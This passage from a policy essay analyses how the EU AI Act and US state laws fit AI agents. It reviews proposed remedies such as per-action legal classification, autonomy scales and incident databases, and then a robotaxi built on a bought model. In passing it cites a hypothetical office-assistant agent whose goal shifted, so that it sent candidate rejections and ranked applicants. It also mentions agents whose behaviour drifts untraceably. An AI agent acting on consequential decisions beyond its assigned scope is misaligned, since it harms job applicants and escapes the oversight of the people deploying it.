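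According to the European Parliament's briefing, the AI Act regulates systems by their risk and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Meyers and colleagues, whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, argue that neither set of rules suits agents. Under the rules for systems, an agent like the office assistant would move in and out of the high-risk category as it worked. Its provider could design it to meet the strictest rules all the time, but then duties meant for hiring would also apply to note-taking. The rules for models are unsuitable because an agent is a complete system, and the compute used to train its model does not show which agents are risky.

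Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the gap to the tools and permissions that people give an agent. Its risks depend on these, so an employer who gives it access to the payroll can raise the risks sharply without creating any new legal duty. The companies that make the tools often fall outside the act's main categories because they provide neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system. California and New York avoid some of these problems by regulating the developer, but their laws do not cover capable agents from small firms.

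*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and treats the AI Act's reliance on a fixed "intended purpose" as a basic flaw, because agents reach goals in ways nobody programmed. This seems overstated. An agent that books flights by an unexpected series of steps is still a booking agent, and a regulator can classify it without predicting the steps. The office assistant is a harder case because its goal changed.

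EU law does address agents to some extent. The Commission's draft presumption about the purpose of general systems would apply to them too, and Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Office has confirmed that autonomy and tool use can be decisive in designating a model as a systemic risk. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also expects providers of the most powerful ones to test them with tools attached, as parts of larger systems. These measures deal much more with what the provider sells than with what the manager later asks the agent to do.

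#### Remedies for agents

Nannini and colleagues say that companies selling general agent platforms can either exclude high-risk uses, both in contracts and in the software, or build for the strictest rules they can reasonably foresee. Excluding uses in software is stronger than excluding them by contract, but its effectiveness depends on where the provider draws the boundary. For example, the provider might block the assistant from recruitment databases but still let it read job applications that arrive by email.

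A more ambitious idea in the same paper is to classify each action as the agent takes it. Every action would belong to a type of decision, which belongs to a business process, which belongs to a domain, and the legal duties attached to each would apply to the action. When the office assistant tried to send a rejection, the software would file the action under employment, recruitment and rejecting a candidate, then hold the message until a person had reviewed it. Meeting notes would go through without review. Of the proposed remedies, this one fits agents best because the duty would follow the task. However, it depends on the software recognising the action. Sending an email is easy to detect, but the harmful step is harder to detect when it is a few lines of text, such as a ranking of applicants in a summary for the manager.

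Another approach is to limit what an agent can do, much as an operational design domain (ODD) limits where a car can drive. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, grade agents on two scales of five levels. Autonomy runs from a person commanding each step to a person only watching. Agency, meaning what the agent can see and affect, runs from reasoning about supplied text to making payments and other changes that are hard to undo. They argue that agents that work more independently should be able to do less, because fewer people are there to catch their mistakes. Designers can add fixed checkpoints, restrict the agent's tools or have it hand difficult cases to a person.

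A legislature could combine the two scales into a joint trigger and regulate agents that score highly on both. This would cover an agent that makes payments unsupervised but miss one that only reads applications and recommends whom to interview. The second agent is at most halfway up the scale of agency, but its recommendations can still keep people from getting jobs. The scales measure reach and reversibility, so a legislature that used them would still need to take account of the domain.

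Meyers and colleagues put more weight on what happens after release. They want every company in the chain to share the information others need to deal with an incident, and they propose a common database of AI incidents, modelled partly on one in American aviation. They also favour regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under official supervision. None of these measures requires predicting an agent's tasks. But a database mostly helps people learn from harm that has already happened, so it suits frequent, repairable mistakes better than rare disasters.

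Some of these mechanisms already apply to the most powerful models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, how the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards. On 16 November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for future advice. No equivalent mechanism covers agents built on less powerful models unless their use is high-risk.

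An agent that learns from its work may behave differently over time. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. That would in effect make traceable behaviour a condition of selling an agent for high-risk work, although nobody has set a numerical limit on drift.

### A robotaxi built on a general-purpose model

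Suppose the robotaxi company stops training its own vision software and buys a general-purpose model from an AI developer. The model describes what the cameras see, and the company's software decides how to drive. Nannini and colleagues explain that a system built on someone else's general-purpose model creates two regulated objects. The amended act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers the providers of both.

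The AI developer has basic duties for any general-purpose model, and stricter ones as well if the model poses systemic risk. These duties are the same whatever industry the customer is in.

The duties that attach to the vehicle, such as declaring the ODD and showing that the car is safe within it, come mainly from vehicle law and fall on the robotaxi company as the manufacturer. Measuring variance also belongs with these duties, because only the company can send the finished car past the same roadworks 500 times and see whether it behaves the same way each time.

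If the company had trained the general-purpose model itself, it would owe both sets of duties. Its duties are less clear if it fine-tunes a bought model, because after enough training on driving alone, the model might no longer be general. Meyers and colleagues expect such grey areas to grow. The original developer would still owe the duties for the original model.

Now suppose the developer updates the model. The old version described a road worker holding up a stop sign as "worker signalling stop". The new one returns "pedestrian at roadside", which is true but omits the signal to stop. The car's software is set to slow down for pedestrians at the roadside and drive on. The description and the software's response are each defensible, but together they create a danger by sending the car into the roadworks.

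Cruise's accident in San Francisco likewise combined a misjudgement by the software with a rule meant for a different kind of collision, but Cruise was responsible for both. If two companies had supplied them, each could have blamed the other.

The robotaxi company should answer to the vehicle authorities for the fault, because it chose the model, decided how the car would respond to each description and put the combined system on the road. In Great Britain, the authorised self-driving entity would answer for how the vehicle behaves. A passenger or a road worker should not have to work out which supplier wrote which code before anyone takes responsibility. Compensation is a separate matter for product liability law, under which the injured person might have a claim against more than one company.

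The developer should still have to help find the cause. Investigators could run the same camera images through both versions of the model, first alone and then with the car's instructions. The fault lies largely in the model if the new version omits the stop sign in every setting, and largely in the system if it does so only when the car's software asks for very short descriptions. Sun and colleagues' distinction between a model and the parts around it is useful here, and the Chinese court in the AlienChat case reasoned similarly when it blamed the developers of the application. In the example, the fault probably lies in how the model was connected to the rest of the system, because the robotaxi company relied on a detail that the developer had never promised to include.

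Supervision is also split between the AI Office, which oversees the model, and a vehicle authority, which approves the car, and neither may have the whole record. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports that the 2026 amendments clarify how the AI Office and national authorities share supervision when one provider makes both the model and the system. That case does not include a robotaxi company that buys its model from another developer. If the model falls below the systemic-risk level, the act does not require the developer to tell the company about serious incidents elsewhere, so the company would need to secure that in its contract.

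The contract should also let the company keep a fixed copy of the model. The company could then test each new version in the finished car before installing it, so an update could not change how the fleet drives before the company had tested it. But this would delay security repairs, so the company would need a faster test for those.
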